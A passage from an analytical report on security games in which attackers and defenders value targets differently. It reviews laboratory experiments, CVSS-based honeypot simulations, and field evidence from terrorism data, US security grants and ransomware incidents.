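In another game, players spent too little on the most valuable node. For *Majoritarian Blotto Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields*, Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues (2015) recruited 148 students at the University of Nottingham to play a Blotto game in which the player with the most points won a fixed prize. Each player divided 120 tokens among the nodes, and whoever put more tokens on a node won it. Each student played the same opponent 45 times.

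One node was worth 2 points in the four-node version and 3 in the five-node version, and every other node was worth 1. A player who wins the large node needs only one small node to win the game, while a player who loses it needs all of them. The large node is therefore more valuable than its points alone.

| Nodes | Large node's share of the points | Equilibrium share of budget | Observed share |
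|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Five | 43% | 58% | 49% |

In both games, players gave the large node less than its equilibrium share, and only in the five-node game did they give it significantly more than its share of the points. They seem to have used the points as a guide and added a little, which would also describe how players treated the higher-value box in the box experiment. The addition was too large in that experiment, where the equilibrium share equaled the share of value, but too small here.

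Players in the Nottingham experiment also concentrated their resources on just enough nodes to win. They did so about 32 percent of the time in the four-node game and 31 percent in the five-node game, compared with 6 and 8 percent in equilibrium. This is risky because losing any one of those nodes usually means losing the game. With practice, players put resources on every node more often, approaching the equilibrium frequency for that strategy.

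### Misjudged odds and protection spread too thin

A defender who knows exactly what a node is worth can still protect it badly. *Network defense and behavioral biases* (Woods, Abdallah and colleagues, 2021) asked 91 Purdue students to defend one critical node against a computer, and analysed the choices of 87. In each round, the student divided 24 units of protection among the links of a network, and the computer then attacked by the route most likely to succeed against that defence. Each student played five networks, ten times each.

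In one network, two routes led to the critical node. Each had two links of its own, and both ended with a shared link. A link with x units of protection stopped an attack with probability 1 − e^(−x/18.2). The best plan was to put all 24 units on the shared link, which stopped the attack 73 percent of the time, because units placed elsewhere protected only one route.

Woods and colleagues expected some students to go wrong because people tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. They described this with the formula

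w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^r)

Here p is the true probability, w(p) is how likely it feels, and r is 1 for someone who judges probabilities correctly. If r is 0.6, a 5 percent chance feels like 14 percent, and a 73 percent chance feels like 61 percent. Someone with this bias overestimates how useful a little protection on several links is and underestimates heavy protection on one link.

But this error alone weakens the defense only slightly. A defender with r = 0.6 should put about 19 units on the shared link and 1.3 on each of the others. That plan stops the attack 69 percent of the time, four percentage points less than the best plan. Spreading the protection evenly over all five links stops it only 55 percent of the time.

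About 26 percent of students put everything on the shared link. In this and two similar networks, about 40 percent put less there than even a very strong misjudgement of probabilities would explain. In a network with an extra link that needed no protection, 46 percent gave that link more than one unit on average. Many students seem to have thought that every link should get some protection.

Woods and colleagues measured r separately by having students choose between attack routes. For example, one route had two links with success probabilities of 42 and 41 percent, or 17 percent overall, while the other had links with probabilities of 6 and 100 percent, or 6 percent overall. Someone with r below about 0.6 would choose the second route, even though it is less likely to succeed. A fifth of the students had an r of at least 0.95, and another fifth were below 0.64.

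Three of the networks had a shared link. After allowing for other tendencies, students who judged probabilities more accurately put clearly more protection on that link in only one of these networks. The effect was weak in the second and not significant in the third. In a simpler comparison, accurate judges also did better with the unnecessary link, where accuracy about probabilities should make no difference, so the measure may partly reflect general ability. A tendency to spread protection evenly predicted mistakes in all five networks.

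Some students preferred to protect the early links, as if it were better to stop the attacker sooner, so they spent less on the shared link at the end. They gained nothing from stopping the attacker early, and they learned the outcome all at once.

### Quantal response

A Nash equilibrium assumes that players never choose an option that is even slightly worse than another. Quantal response replaces this with the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always. In its most common form, a player chooses option i with probability

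P_i = e^(λu_i) / Σ_j e^(λu_j)

where u_i is the expected payoff from option i and the sum covers all the options. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and λ = 0.7, a player chooses the better one 67 percent of the time if it pays 1 more, and 89 percent of the time if it pays 3 more. In a quantal response equilibrium, both sides choose this way and each correctly expects the other's probabilities.

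In the Nash equilibrium of the guard game, a player's own values have no effect on its own strategy, but in a quantal response equilibrium, a player chooses an option more often when it values that option more. The table shows the difference for one guard, two nodes worth 8 and 2 to the defender, and λ = 0.7.

| Attacker's values | Coverage of node 1: Nash | Coverage of node 1: quantal response | Attacks on node 1: Nash | Attacks on node 1: quantal response |
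|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 | 33% | 53% | 20% | 22% |
| 8, 2 | 80% | 84% | 20% | 43% |

With quantal response, the defender guards the node it values more heavily than it should when the attacker prefers the other node. The attacker strikes node 1 about twice as often when it values that node more, although the Nash prediction stays the same. Doubling all of one side's values has the same effect as doubling its λ, so it can change what people do even though it leaves the Nash equilibrium unchanged.

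In *Bilateral Conflict*, Holt and Palfrey (2022) tested whether a player's own payoffs affect its choices. In their game, the attacker chooses between two attacks and the defender between two defences, each designed to stop a different attack. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The second attack always gained the attacker 7 against the wrong defence and 4 against the right one, while the gains from the first attack varied. Ninety-six students at the University of Virginia played in pairs, with high gains from the first attack in 20 rounds and low gains in another 20.

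For half of the students, the first attack gained either 2 or 8 in one set of rounds, depending on the defence, and 6 or 12 in the other. The defender lost the extra 4 whichever defence they had chosen, and by Tewolde's rule such a shift can't change the defender's best response. The increase therefore worked like a change in the attacker's values alone, even though the game stayed zero-sum. For the other half of the students, the first attack's gains doubled from 3 or 6 to 6 or 12.

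| First attack's gains against the right and wrong defence | Use of first attack: Nash | Quantal response | Observed | Use of matching defence: Nash | Quantal response | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 33% | 36% | 33% | 44% | 54% | 59% |
| 3, 6 | 50% | 41% | 49% | 33% | 42% | 34% |
| 6, 12 | 33% | 59% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 82% |

The Nash prediction failed badly in the last row. When the first attack became more rewarding, attackers should have used it no more often, or even less often, because defenders should have shifted toward stopping it. Defenders did shift, but not quite far enough, and attackers used it much more often.

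Holt and Palfrey chose a single value of λ, 0.7, to match the data, and with it quantal response fits the results better overall than the Nash prediction does. But when the gains were 3 and 6, the Nash prediction was almost exactly right, and quantal response was off by about eight points for both sides.

### Recovering values from behaviour

Outside the laboratory, a researcher who sees only choices has to infer the values behind them. Holt and Palfrey tried this with their own data. They treated the second attack's gains of 7 and 4 as unknown and searched for the values that made the students' choices most likely under each theory.

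| | Gain against the wrong defence | Gain against the right defence |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 7 | 4 |
| Estimate assuming quantal response | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Estimate assuming Nash equilibrium | 7.6 | 3.1 |

The quantal response estimates did not differ significantly from the true values, while the Nash estimates did. The test was partly circular because Holt and Palfrey had set λ at 0.7 using the true payoffs. But when they estimated λ together with the two gains, they got almost the same estimates, 7.2 and 3.7, with λ at 0.75.

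This was still easier than estimating values from real attacks. The researchers knew the first attack's gains and that the defender lost exactly what the attacker gained, so they had to recover only one set of values. Someone who thinks the two sides value nodes differently has to estimate a_i and d_i separately.

An analyst who assumes the wrong theory of behaviour could then misjudge how the two sides' values differ. In the guard game with values of 8 and 2 for the defender and 3 and 6 for the attacker, the quantal response defender guards node 1 for 53 percent of the time. In a Nash equilibrium, the share of time spent guarding node 1 is c_1 = a_1/(a_1 + a_2), where a_1 and a_2 are the attacker's values for the two nodes. An analyst who relied on that formula would conclude that the attacker slightly prefers node 1, when it actually values node 2 twice as much.

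### Which predictions survive

Experiments supported the predictions about who benefits when values change. Each side won more often when its own prize rose, even when both sides spent too much. Predictions about exact amounts were less reliable, and the prediction that defenders should give up when a siege is hopeless failed almost completely.

In experiments, people's own payoffs affect their choices, and this result does the most to undermine the Nash equilibrium prediction for the guard game. An attacker may strike its favourite node more often than it predicts.

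Steering an attacker is also riskier than theory suggests. If the defender commits to guarding node 1 a third of the time and node 2 two thirds of the time, an attacker who values them at 3 and 6 is indifferent between them. Theorists usually assume that this attacker will strike node 2, in which case the defender loses 0.67 on average. A quantal response attacker would choose each node half the time, whatever its λ, and the defender would lose 3 on average. That is almost twice the expected loss of 1.6 that the defender could guarantee not to exceed by ignoring the attacker's values.

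A defence that allows for attackers' mistakes may do better. Holt and Palfrey describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which 40 paid online participants attacked the gates of a simulated Los Angeles airport. A defence designed against quantal response usually stopped more attacks than the alternatives.

None of the experiments with two human players gave them opposite rankings of several nodes. In the weakest-link and siege games, the sides differed only in how much they valued the whole prize, and in the other games they had the same values. Theory is therefore the main support for the central prediction about differing values, which is that a defender can benefit from leaving the attacker a node that the defender can spare.

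## What computed case studies show

Computed case studies can cover what the experiments left out, because a researcher can give the two sides any values. The researcher takes a network, assigns each side a value profile, solves for the defender's best strategy, and calculates how that strategy performs against attackers it was not designed for. A case study also takes at least some of its numbers from real systems, unlike Pan and colleagues' grid game, which used invented payoffs.

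### From one vulnerability score to two values

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, studied networks with eight real security flaws, including Log4Shell, in a widely used logging library, and Ripple20, a family of flaws in networking software on millions of connected devices. The values come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines scores for impact (the harm an attack would do) and exploitability (how easy the attack is).

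The researchers first turn the ease of attack into a probability of success, p. They then calculate two raw values for each node:

- defender's loss: p × impact − (1 − p) × r
- attacker's gain: p × base score − (1 − p) × exploitability

Here r is the defender's reward when an attack fails, set at 5 for computer systems and 8 for physical devices. Log4Shell has a p of 0.73, an impact of 6.0, a base score of 10 and an exploitability of 3.89, so its raw loss is 3.03 and its raw gain is 6.25. The researchers then rescale each list to run from 1 to 10. Log4Shell ranks first in both lists, so its a_i and d_i are both 10.

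The formulas and the game come from *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). The defender places a honeypot that imitates one node, and c_i is the probability that it imitates node i. The attacker knows these probabilities but not where the honeypot is. If the attacker falls for the honeypot, the defender gains 5a_i and the attacker loses the same amount. Otherwise the attacker gains 10a_i and the defender loses 10d_i. Each side's spending on the attack or the honeypot counts as a gain for the other.

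### Small gains and large percentages

Rahman and colleagues compared the standard commitment, which assumes a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour, with one designed for a quantal response attacker. The table gives the defender's losses in the 16-node network under two versions of the scoring system.

| Defender's strategy | Loss, version 2 | Loss, version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot on the most valuable node | 92.9 | 107.0 |
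| Honeypot placed uniformly at random | 84.5 | 97.8 |
| Standard commitment, against the attacker it assumes | 63.1 | 76.9 |
| Standard commitment, against a quantal response attacker | about 80 | 77.4 |
| Quantal response commitment, λ = 2, against the attacker it assumes | 65.5 | 77.3 |

The researchers then let the defender misjudge the attacker's precision, λ. They tested every pairing of six assumed and six true values, from 0.5 to 50, in two networks and with two versions of the scores, for a total of 144 scenarios. The quantal response commitment did better than the standard one in all of them, but with version 3 scores and 16 nodes it gained only 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1 percent of the loss.

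The paper's headline gains of 46 to 175 percent come from a separate test with 25 combinations of rewards, penalties and costs, and they are hard to interpret. At the default settings, the reported gain is at least 77 percent in this test, but in the main 16-node games it is under 1 percent for version 3 and roughly 18 percent for version 2. The researchers rescaled the payoffs for each combination, which may explain the difference. Percentages also depend on where the scale puts zero. For example, a 175 percent improvement would turn a loss of 40 into a gain of 30.

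The 144 scenarios don't include a very confused attacker either. With successful attacks worth up to 100 points before costs, even an attacker with λ = 0.5 is about 150 times as likely to choose one node as another whose payoff is 10 points lower. A λ estimated from experiments with other payoffs therefore doesn't apply to these scenarios.

In a tougher test, Rahman and colleagues tried the commitment designed for λ = 2, without adjusting it, against 18 attackers who follow other rules. It did better than the standard commitment against 12 of them, including some with a different kind of random error and some who settle for any node within half a point of the best. Its advantage was up to 1.08 points when an attacker of this last kind picked whichever of those nodes hurt the defender most. It did worse than the standard commitment, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four attackers who usually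 or always pick a single best node. The two commitments practically tied against the remaining two attackers.

### Why ties are expensive

The two commitments put the honeypot on nearly the same nodes with nearly the same probabilities. Most of the difference in results comes from ties, as a small guard game shows. Suppose three nodes are worth 6 each to the attacker, and 6, 6 and 9 to the defender. One guard covers each node a third of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 4 from striking any node. The defender expects to lose 4 if the attacker strikes either of the first two nodes and 6 if it strikes the third.

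The standard calculation assumes that the attacker breaks the tie among the three nodes by avoiding the third, which gives an expected loss of 4. An attacker who chooses evenly among the three causes an average loss of 4.67. If the defender instead covers the third node 36 percent of the time and the others 32 percent each, the attacker expects 3.84 from the third node and 4.08 from each of the others. A quantal response attacker with λ = 10 then strikes the third node only 4 percent of the time, and the average loss falls to 4.15, so this small change in coverage removes most of the extra loss caused by the tie.

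In the 16-node game with version 3 scores, the standard commitment makes three Log4Shell servers and two Ripple20 gateways equally attractive. Because all the other payments pass from one side to the other, the defender's losses at these tied nodes differ only by

10(1 − c_i)(d_i − a_i)

Sayed and colleagues value Ripple20 at 9.85 for the defender and 9.69 for the attacker, a difference of 0.16, while the two sides' values for Log4Shell are equal. With coverage of about 20 percent, the defender loses about 1.3 points more (10 × 0.8 × 0.16) from an attack on a gateway than from one on a Log4Shell server. An attacker who splits its attacks evenly goes to a gateway two fifths of the time, which adds half a point to the defender's average loss. This is the loss Rahman and colleagues found. If the attacker and defender agreed on the value of every node, the tie would not add to the defender's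 loss.

Ties cause larger losses in games with random payoffs. Bulinski and colleagues drew the leader's payoffs at random from between −W and W. They proved that the best commitment is a mixture with a tie loss of Δ or less with probability at most proportional to Δ/W, so small losses are rare when the range is wide. The loss in the honeypot game is small because the two sides' values agree closely.

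Guo and colleagues measured how often a defender restricted to fixed patrol routes cannot break a tie in its own favour. They generated 50 random games in each of ten settings, with 400 to 800 nodes and three or five patrols. Depending on the setting, the predicted payoff from the standard commitment was higher than the defender could secure in 18 to 38 percent of games. A different commitment would have secured more in only 4 to 14 percent of games, so the usual problem was the overestimated payoff rather than the choice of commitment.

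### When the attacker has watched for thirty nights

An attacker who chooses perfectly but has to estimate the coverage can also pick the target that is worse for the defender when the two are tied. Suppose the attacker watches for 30 nights in the guard game where the nodes are worth 8 and 2 to the defender and 3 and 6 to the attacker. It strikes node 1 if it has seen the guard there on fewer than 10 nights.

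| Coverage of node 1 | Defender's loss if the attacker knows the coverage | Chance of a strike on node 1 after 30 nights | Defender's loss after 30 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 43% | 2.68 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 18% | 1.51 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2% | 1.06 |

Ignoring the attacker's values would limit the loss to 1.6, and the exact commitment now does worse than that. More observation barely helps, because an estimate centred on the tipping point falls on the wrong side nearly half the time, however precise it is.

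*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* compared two kinds of commitment in random games with five targets and independently drawn payoffs. On average, the exact commitment fell well short of its theoretical payoff even after many observations. Commitments with a margin that shrinks as observations accumulate did much better, and their remaining shortfall roughly halved each time the number of observations quadrupled.

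### When value changes the method of attack

In most of these models, the attacker chooses which node to attack but not the method. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (Park and Dagher, 2025) lets the attacker choose both. A method with success probability p and cost C has an expected payoff of pV − C at an undefended node worth V to the attacker. Phishing succeeds 70 percent of the time and costs 3, while other forms of social engineering succeed 80 percent of the time and cost 4. The attacker therefore does better with the other forms when 0.8V − 4 exceeds 0.7V − 3, that is, when V is above 10.

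In simulations with nodes worth 20, 15, 10 and 5, attackers favoured social engineering at the two most valuable nodes and phishing at the other two. The model gives both sides the same node values, and only costs make the game non-zero-sum. If the values differed, the attacker's value would determine the method. For example, an attacker who valued a node at 5 would use phishing there, even if the defender valued it at 20 and expected social engineering.

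Some of the other results follow directly from the assumptions. Attackers seldom used ransomware. Park and Dagher gave it a 30 percent chance of success and a cost of 8, so on average it would lose money even at the node worth 20. They also found that defenders do better in networks with more nodes. But the node values add up to 50 in every network they compare, so nodes in larger networks are worth less on average.

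### How the formula creates disagreement

CVSS rates a flaw, not the contents of the machine that has it. Two servers with Log4Shell get the same base score even if one holds the customer database and the other holds nothing important. Node values based on this score can't reflect an attacker's wish for publicity or a hospital's need for its appointment system.

The disagreement in the honeypot game comes largely from the reward r. Rahman and colleagues set it higher for physical devices to reflect the greater consequences of losing them. But the formula subtracts r from the defender's loss, so a higher r makes these devices less valuable to the defender. The Exchange email server and the VeraEdge controller have the same impact score, base score and probability of success, yet the defender values the server twice as much as the controller. The last column of the table recalculates the defender's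 version 3 values with r at 5 for every node.

| Node | Attacker's value | Defender's value, as published | Defender's value, r = 5 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ripple20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Heartbleed | 6.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Exchange | 3.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| VeraEdge (physical) | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Shekar endoscope (physical) | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Siemens controller (physical) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
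| SharePoint | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

With a single r, the two profiles are nearly the same. Stretching the lists also changes the ratios between nodes, which matter most when the two sides disagree. Log4Shell is worth 2.4 times as much as Heartbleed to the defender before stretching, but only 1.5 times as much afterwards. Four of the eight nodes start with a negative loss, so the defender would gain on average from an attack there. Stretching makes all four losses positive.

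Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) assigned values this way in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, which models a website that switches between programming languages and databases to confuse attackers. They set the defender's loss to the impact score and the attacker's gain to the base score. The base score includes the impact score, so the two sides can value a flaw differently only because some flaws are easier to exploit than others.

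The disagreement between the two sides would be more informative if their values came from separate sources. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) takes the defender's loss from a financial simulation of the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, which gave an average of $92.6 million, and the attacker's prize from ransom demands of $15 million to $30 million. But the paper's written algorithm calculates the attacker's payoff from the defender's loss. This slip doesn't affect the rule for when to isolate the network, because the rule ignores the attacker's payoff. The paper values the company as a whole, so its figures don't show how the two sides would rank individual nodes.

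### What to vary, and what remains unknown

A sensitivity check on the values should change a_i and d_i separately at each node, by enough to reverse some rankings. Sengupta and colleagues varied the probability of each attacker type by up to 100 percent in either direction but did not vary the values. Rahman and colleagues mostly varied λ, costs and the multipliers for capture and escape. They also varied r, and the gain was smallest, at 46 percent, when r was zero.

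Changing one side's values can matter much more. Suppose the Log4Shell servers were worth 8 to the defender instead of 10, and the attacker's values and the coverage stayed the same. The defender's losses at the five tied nodes would differ by about 17 points instead of 1.3, and an even split of attacks would add about 7 points to the defender's loss instead of half a point.

CVSS versions 2 and 3 assign different values to the same flaws, so comparing them shows how those values affect the defence. Sayed and colleagues found that the best defence covers six nodes under version 2 but only three under version 3. The flaw most worth fixing is Ripple20 under version 2 and, by a small margin, Log4Shell under version 3. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found the same five most critical nodes whether they assumed a perfect attacker or a quantal response one. In these networks, the defender's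 priorities depend more on the values chosen than on the attacker model.

These simulations can't show what real attackers want, whether they learn the coverage, or whether they mistake honeypots for real machines. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker strikes once and never learns, that both networks use the same eight flaws, and that their values of λ come from studies of physical security. More scenarios of the same kind wouldn't settle these questions, because a formula sets every simulated attacker's goals.

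## What records of real attacks and defences show

At best, records of real attacks list what attackers struck and how, what damage followed, and how well the defender had protected the target. They do not include the values that the attacker and the defender placed on the target, a_i and d_i.

### Why weak nodes and valued nodes look alike

An attacker choosing between nodes compares a_i(1 − c_i), the value of each node to the attacker multiplied by the chance that an attack there succeeds. Suppose an intruder breaks into a company's website instead of its database. The database is worth 6 to the intruder, and an attack on it would succeed 40 percent of the time, so the expected gain is 2.4. The intruder might value the website at 6 and expect to succeed 45 percent of the time, or value it at 3 and expect to succeed 90 percent of the time. The expected gain is 2.7 in either case, and the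 attack leaves the same entry in the company's logs.

Seeing how an attacker responds to a change in protection narrows the range of values the attacker could place on each node. Suppose attacks succeed 80 percent of the time at node 1 and 60 percent at node 2, and the attacker strikes node 1. Node 1 must then be worth at least three quarters as much to the attacker as node 2. If extra guards cut the success rate at node 1 to 30 percent and the attacker moves to node 2, node 1 can be worth at most twice as much as node 2. The ratio a_1/a_2 is then between 0.75 and 2, so the attacker could still value either node more. If the attacker had stayed at node 1, the ratio would have to be at least 2.

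To set even these loose limits, an analyst must know how likely the attacker thought each attack was to succeed, and must assume that both attacks cost the same. Without these, a move from one node to another shows only that the attacker responds to difficulty and finds the second node an acceptable replacement.

Counting attacks can also mislead. When both sides move simultaneously in the guard game, the defender's values determine how often the attacker strikes each covered node in equilibrium. If the defender commits first, the attack may fall on a node the defender was willing to sacrifice. Bier notes that occasional small or moderate attacks could therefore be a sign that a defence is working.

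### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973, which made one kind of attack harder from a known date. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used this change and five other policies to study how terrorists adjust. According to a University of Alabama article, *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, they expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as firms do. If one type of attack required more resources than before, a group would switch to a similar one.

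Their data were quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988, meaning attacks whose victims, perpetrators or location involve more than one country. Their method, vector autoregression with intervention analysis, predicts the number of attacks of each type from earlier numbers of all types. It also includes a variable for each policy, and this variable changes value when the policy begins. This lets researchers estimate how a policy affected several types of attack together, including types it did not target.

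Metal detectors reduced aircraft hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying US embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. Tougher US laws in 1984 and the bombing of Libya in 1986 had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, plot the same shift using an updated database. Hijackings fell sharply in the three years after January 1973, while other hostage-taking rose. Both kinds of attack could bring terrorists ransom money, the release of prisoners and wide media coverage, so one would be a reasonable substitute for the other.

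CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, summarizes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley. Across five studies, tighter airport security meant about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Each change was statistically significant, but the combined effect was not.

The measures may still have had some effect, because a combined effect that is not significant could be a modest fall or a modest rise. Four of the five studies also used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are closer to repeated analyses of one historical episode than to separate tests. Public Safety Canada, a government department, reports in its summary of the same review that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

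Adding up attacks also means counting a hijacking and a kidnapping as equally bad. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that the kidnappings that replaced hijackings in the 1970s caused more casualties. If terrorists got much the same publicity and bargaining power from either, the switch left their gain roughly unchanged but increased the harm to governments and victims. This is some of the better field evidence that the two sides value attacks in different proportions, although it depends on an assumption about what the terrorists wanted.

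The totals also combine people with different aims. Many hijackers on the American East Coast in the early 1980s wanted to reach Cuba and claim asylum there, which kidnapping a diplomat would not have helped them do. These hijackers responded to the new defences by changing their method while still targeting aircraft. Some carried bottles of supposedly flammable liquid, which metal detectors could not find, and others had earlier smuggled plastic guns aboard.

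### Separating difficulty from desire

Over several decades, terrorists changed their targets for more than one reason. In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, Brandt and Sandler (2010) studied attacks on officials, the military, businesses and private individuals. Their changepoint model assumes that each type of target is attacked at a steady average rate until that rate shifts, and it estimates the number and timing of these shifts from the attack counts.

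Private individuals became terrorists' preferred targets as governments protected other targets better and terrorists sought more deaths. Attackers also came to favour harming people over damaging property, whichever type of target they chose. Brandt and Sandler link these shifts to security technology, state sponsorship and the growing dominance of religious fundamentalists. They attribute some of the change to terrorists' "tastes", which in this report's terms means changes in a_i.

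In *Terrorist attack and target diversity*, Santifort, Sandler and Brandt (2013) extended the analysis to domestic attacks over 40 years and found that bombing private individuals became the preferred combination of attack and target there too. The shared trend doesn't show how much of the change came from better protection of other targets and how much from a greater wish to kill, because either would lead to more attacks on crowds.

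Analysts can learn more when attackers' motives change suddenly and defences do not obviously change. In April 1986, the United States bombed Libya from British airbases after an attack on a Berlin discotheque. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and returned to their earlier average in about a year. Those targets had probably not become easier to hit, so the likelier explanation is that the bombing made them more attractive. Some groups may have brought forward attacks they were already planning.

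Researchers can also look for attackers who don't switch targets when conditions change. Polo, a political scientist at the University of Essex, compared terrorist organisations from 1995 to 2007 and studied the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from 1987 to 2004. Indiscriminate repression did not change the targets of groups that would suffer serious political damage from attacking civilians. The prospect of losing supporters presumably made civilian targets less valuable to those groups, even if they were easy to reach.

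Comparing different groups in the same place could also help. If two organisations face the same guards in the same city and choose different targets, protection alone can't explain the difference, though a difference in capability might. Wright (2013), in *Terrorism, Ideology and Target Selection*, assembled data on Western Europe from 1965 to 2005 to examine how ideology affects target choice. Wright observed that writers had often speculated about this link without testing it rigorously.

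An attacker's values can also change during the period under study. Clauset (2010) examined attacks by Palestinian groups alongside public opinion and Israeli countermeasures. Public support, competition between groups and the rewards of non-violent politics all affected the groups' behaviour, and these effects changed over time. A single set of weights fitted to decades of attacks might not describe any of those groups in any particular year.

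### How the United States divides security grants

Published spending is an imperfect guide to a government's values, because the amount it spends on a place also depends on law and politics. In the 2005 budget year, several homeland-security programmes guaranteed each state at least 0.75 percent of their funds, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Bier criticised this minimum, and critics complained that Wyoming received more per resident than New York.

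Congress has since lowered the minimum to 0.35 percent for 2012 onwards, but the percentage now applies to the combined funds for state and city grants (U.S. Code, 2019). The current rules are in the Federal Emergency Management Agency's notice, *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026). As first issued in June 2026, it allocated $394.25 million to states and territories, $584.25 million to 44 urban areas and $85.5 million to border security.

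The minimum was $4,362,750 for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Of these 52 jurisdictions, 38 received exactly that amount. Together with smaller guarantees for four territories, the minimums made up 59 percent of the state programme, compared with about 40 percent under the old rule. The share rose because the legal percentage, though less than half what it was, applies to a larger base.

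| Recipient | State grant | City grants | Total per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $59.2 million | $142.5 million | $10.00 |
| Wyoming | $4.4 million | None | $7.60 |

The last column uses 2020 census populations. On state grants alone, Wyoming would still receive more than twice as much per resident as New York ($7.60 against $2.90). Adding the city grants puts New York ahead, because the New York area receives nearly a quarter of that programme's money.

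For amounts above the minimum, FEMA assesses relative risk in three parts. Threat covers reports of possible attacks, vulnerability covers features that would make an attack more likely to succeed, and consequence covers population, economic output and infrastructure. Consequence is the closest to d_i. The formula has no separate term for what attackers would gain, though their preferences may influence the threat reports.

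The grants are therefore weak evidence of how the government values most places. Wyoming and the District of Columbia receive the same state grant because the risk formula would have given neither more than the minimum. Even without a minimum, a larger grant wouldn't prove that a place was more valuable. The place might be cheaper to protect, or an extra dollar might do more good there.

Bier cites Benjamin Zycher's argument that payments to low-risk places can be worthwhile if they win enough political support for more urgent spending. On that view, Wyoming's minimum payment is partly a way to win support for protecting New York. States also spread resources to low-risk places. California gave each county a base amount of $5,000, and an official in a rural county of Washington state admitted that the county had received equipment it would not use and that Seattle needed more.

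Recipients don't choose freely what to buy either. FEMA requires them to spend at least 30 percent of their state and city grants on national priorities, including 3 percent on election security and 10 percent on border and immigration enforcement. It also withholds 20 percent of each award until the recipient proves it has met the election requirements, such as checking the citizenship of registered voters. CBS News' *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding* (2026) describes a legal challenge to such conditions. A state that spends 10 percent on immigration enforcement may therefore be following these rules rather than its own assessment of terrorism risk.

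Total spending is no easier to interpret. Mathews and Lowenberg cite an estimate by Sandler, Arce and Enders that the surge in counterterrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 produced only five to eight cents of benefit per dollar. We can't tell from the budget alone whether governments overspent or the public cared about losses that the estimate left out, such as fear.

### Official lists of important assets

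Governments also list the assets they consider critical, and these lists depend heavily on who fills them in. In 2006, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the department's national database had 77,069 entries, including a petting zoo and a popcorn factory. Indiana had more entries than any other state, including New York and California. The counts differed partly because some states interpreted the request for important sites more broadly than others.

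Rules for federal computer systems are more precise. In 2018, the White House budget office told civilian agencies to identify their "high value assets" on any of three grounds:

- The system holds information of high value "to the Government or its adversaries".
- The agency could not carry out its essential functions in time without the system.
- The system is critical to the security of civilian government as a whole.

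The last two grounds concern the defender's loss. The first combines both sides' values in one test, so a system can qualify because a foreign intelligence service would want its contents, even if the agency could manage without the system. This makes the list more likely to include nodes that a defender would overlook. But a single label doesn't separate a_i from d_i, and an agency that wanted to steer attackers towards less damaging targets would need to record the two separately.

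### Ransoms and the damage behind them

Unlike most attacks, extortion can leave a record of a price. In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The Justice Department recovered 63.7 bitcoin the following month, but a fall in bitcoin's price had reduced their value to about $2.3 million.

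The payment was much smaller than what was at stake for the public. The pipeline stopped for five days, and drivers across the Southeast found filling stations without fuel. DarkSide had attacked the company's business computers, not the pipeline's controls, and Colonial shut the pipeline down to keep the damage from spreading. To the public, the business network was worth as much as the fuel that would stop flowing if Colonial no longer trusted the network.

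DarkSide said afterwards that it wanted money and was "not creating problems for society". That fits a ransom gang's motive, but the group had good reason to say so once the US government was looking for its members. The claim is also only partly convincing, because the prospect of disruption makes victims pay.

The gap was wider at Change Healthcare, a company owned by UnitedHealth that processes medical claims and payments. Criminals encrypted its systems in February 2024. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told the Senate Finance Committee that the company had paid a $22 million ransom. UnitedHealth put the total cost of the attack in 2024 at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times the ransom.

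Even that figure leaves out much of the harm to others. Pharmacies couldn't process prescriptions normally, and hospitals waited for payment. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74 percent of responding hospitals reported direct effects on patient care. The attackers had entered through a remote-access portal that lacked a second login check. The portal was worth little in itself, but it gave access to systems that much of American healthcare relied on.

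Someone claiming to have carried out the break-in complained online that the gang's leaders had kept the whole payment. If so, the ransom overstates what that person gained. The payment still shows that UnitedHealth expected paying to be worth at least $22 million, but not how much more the company would have paid.

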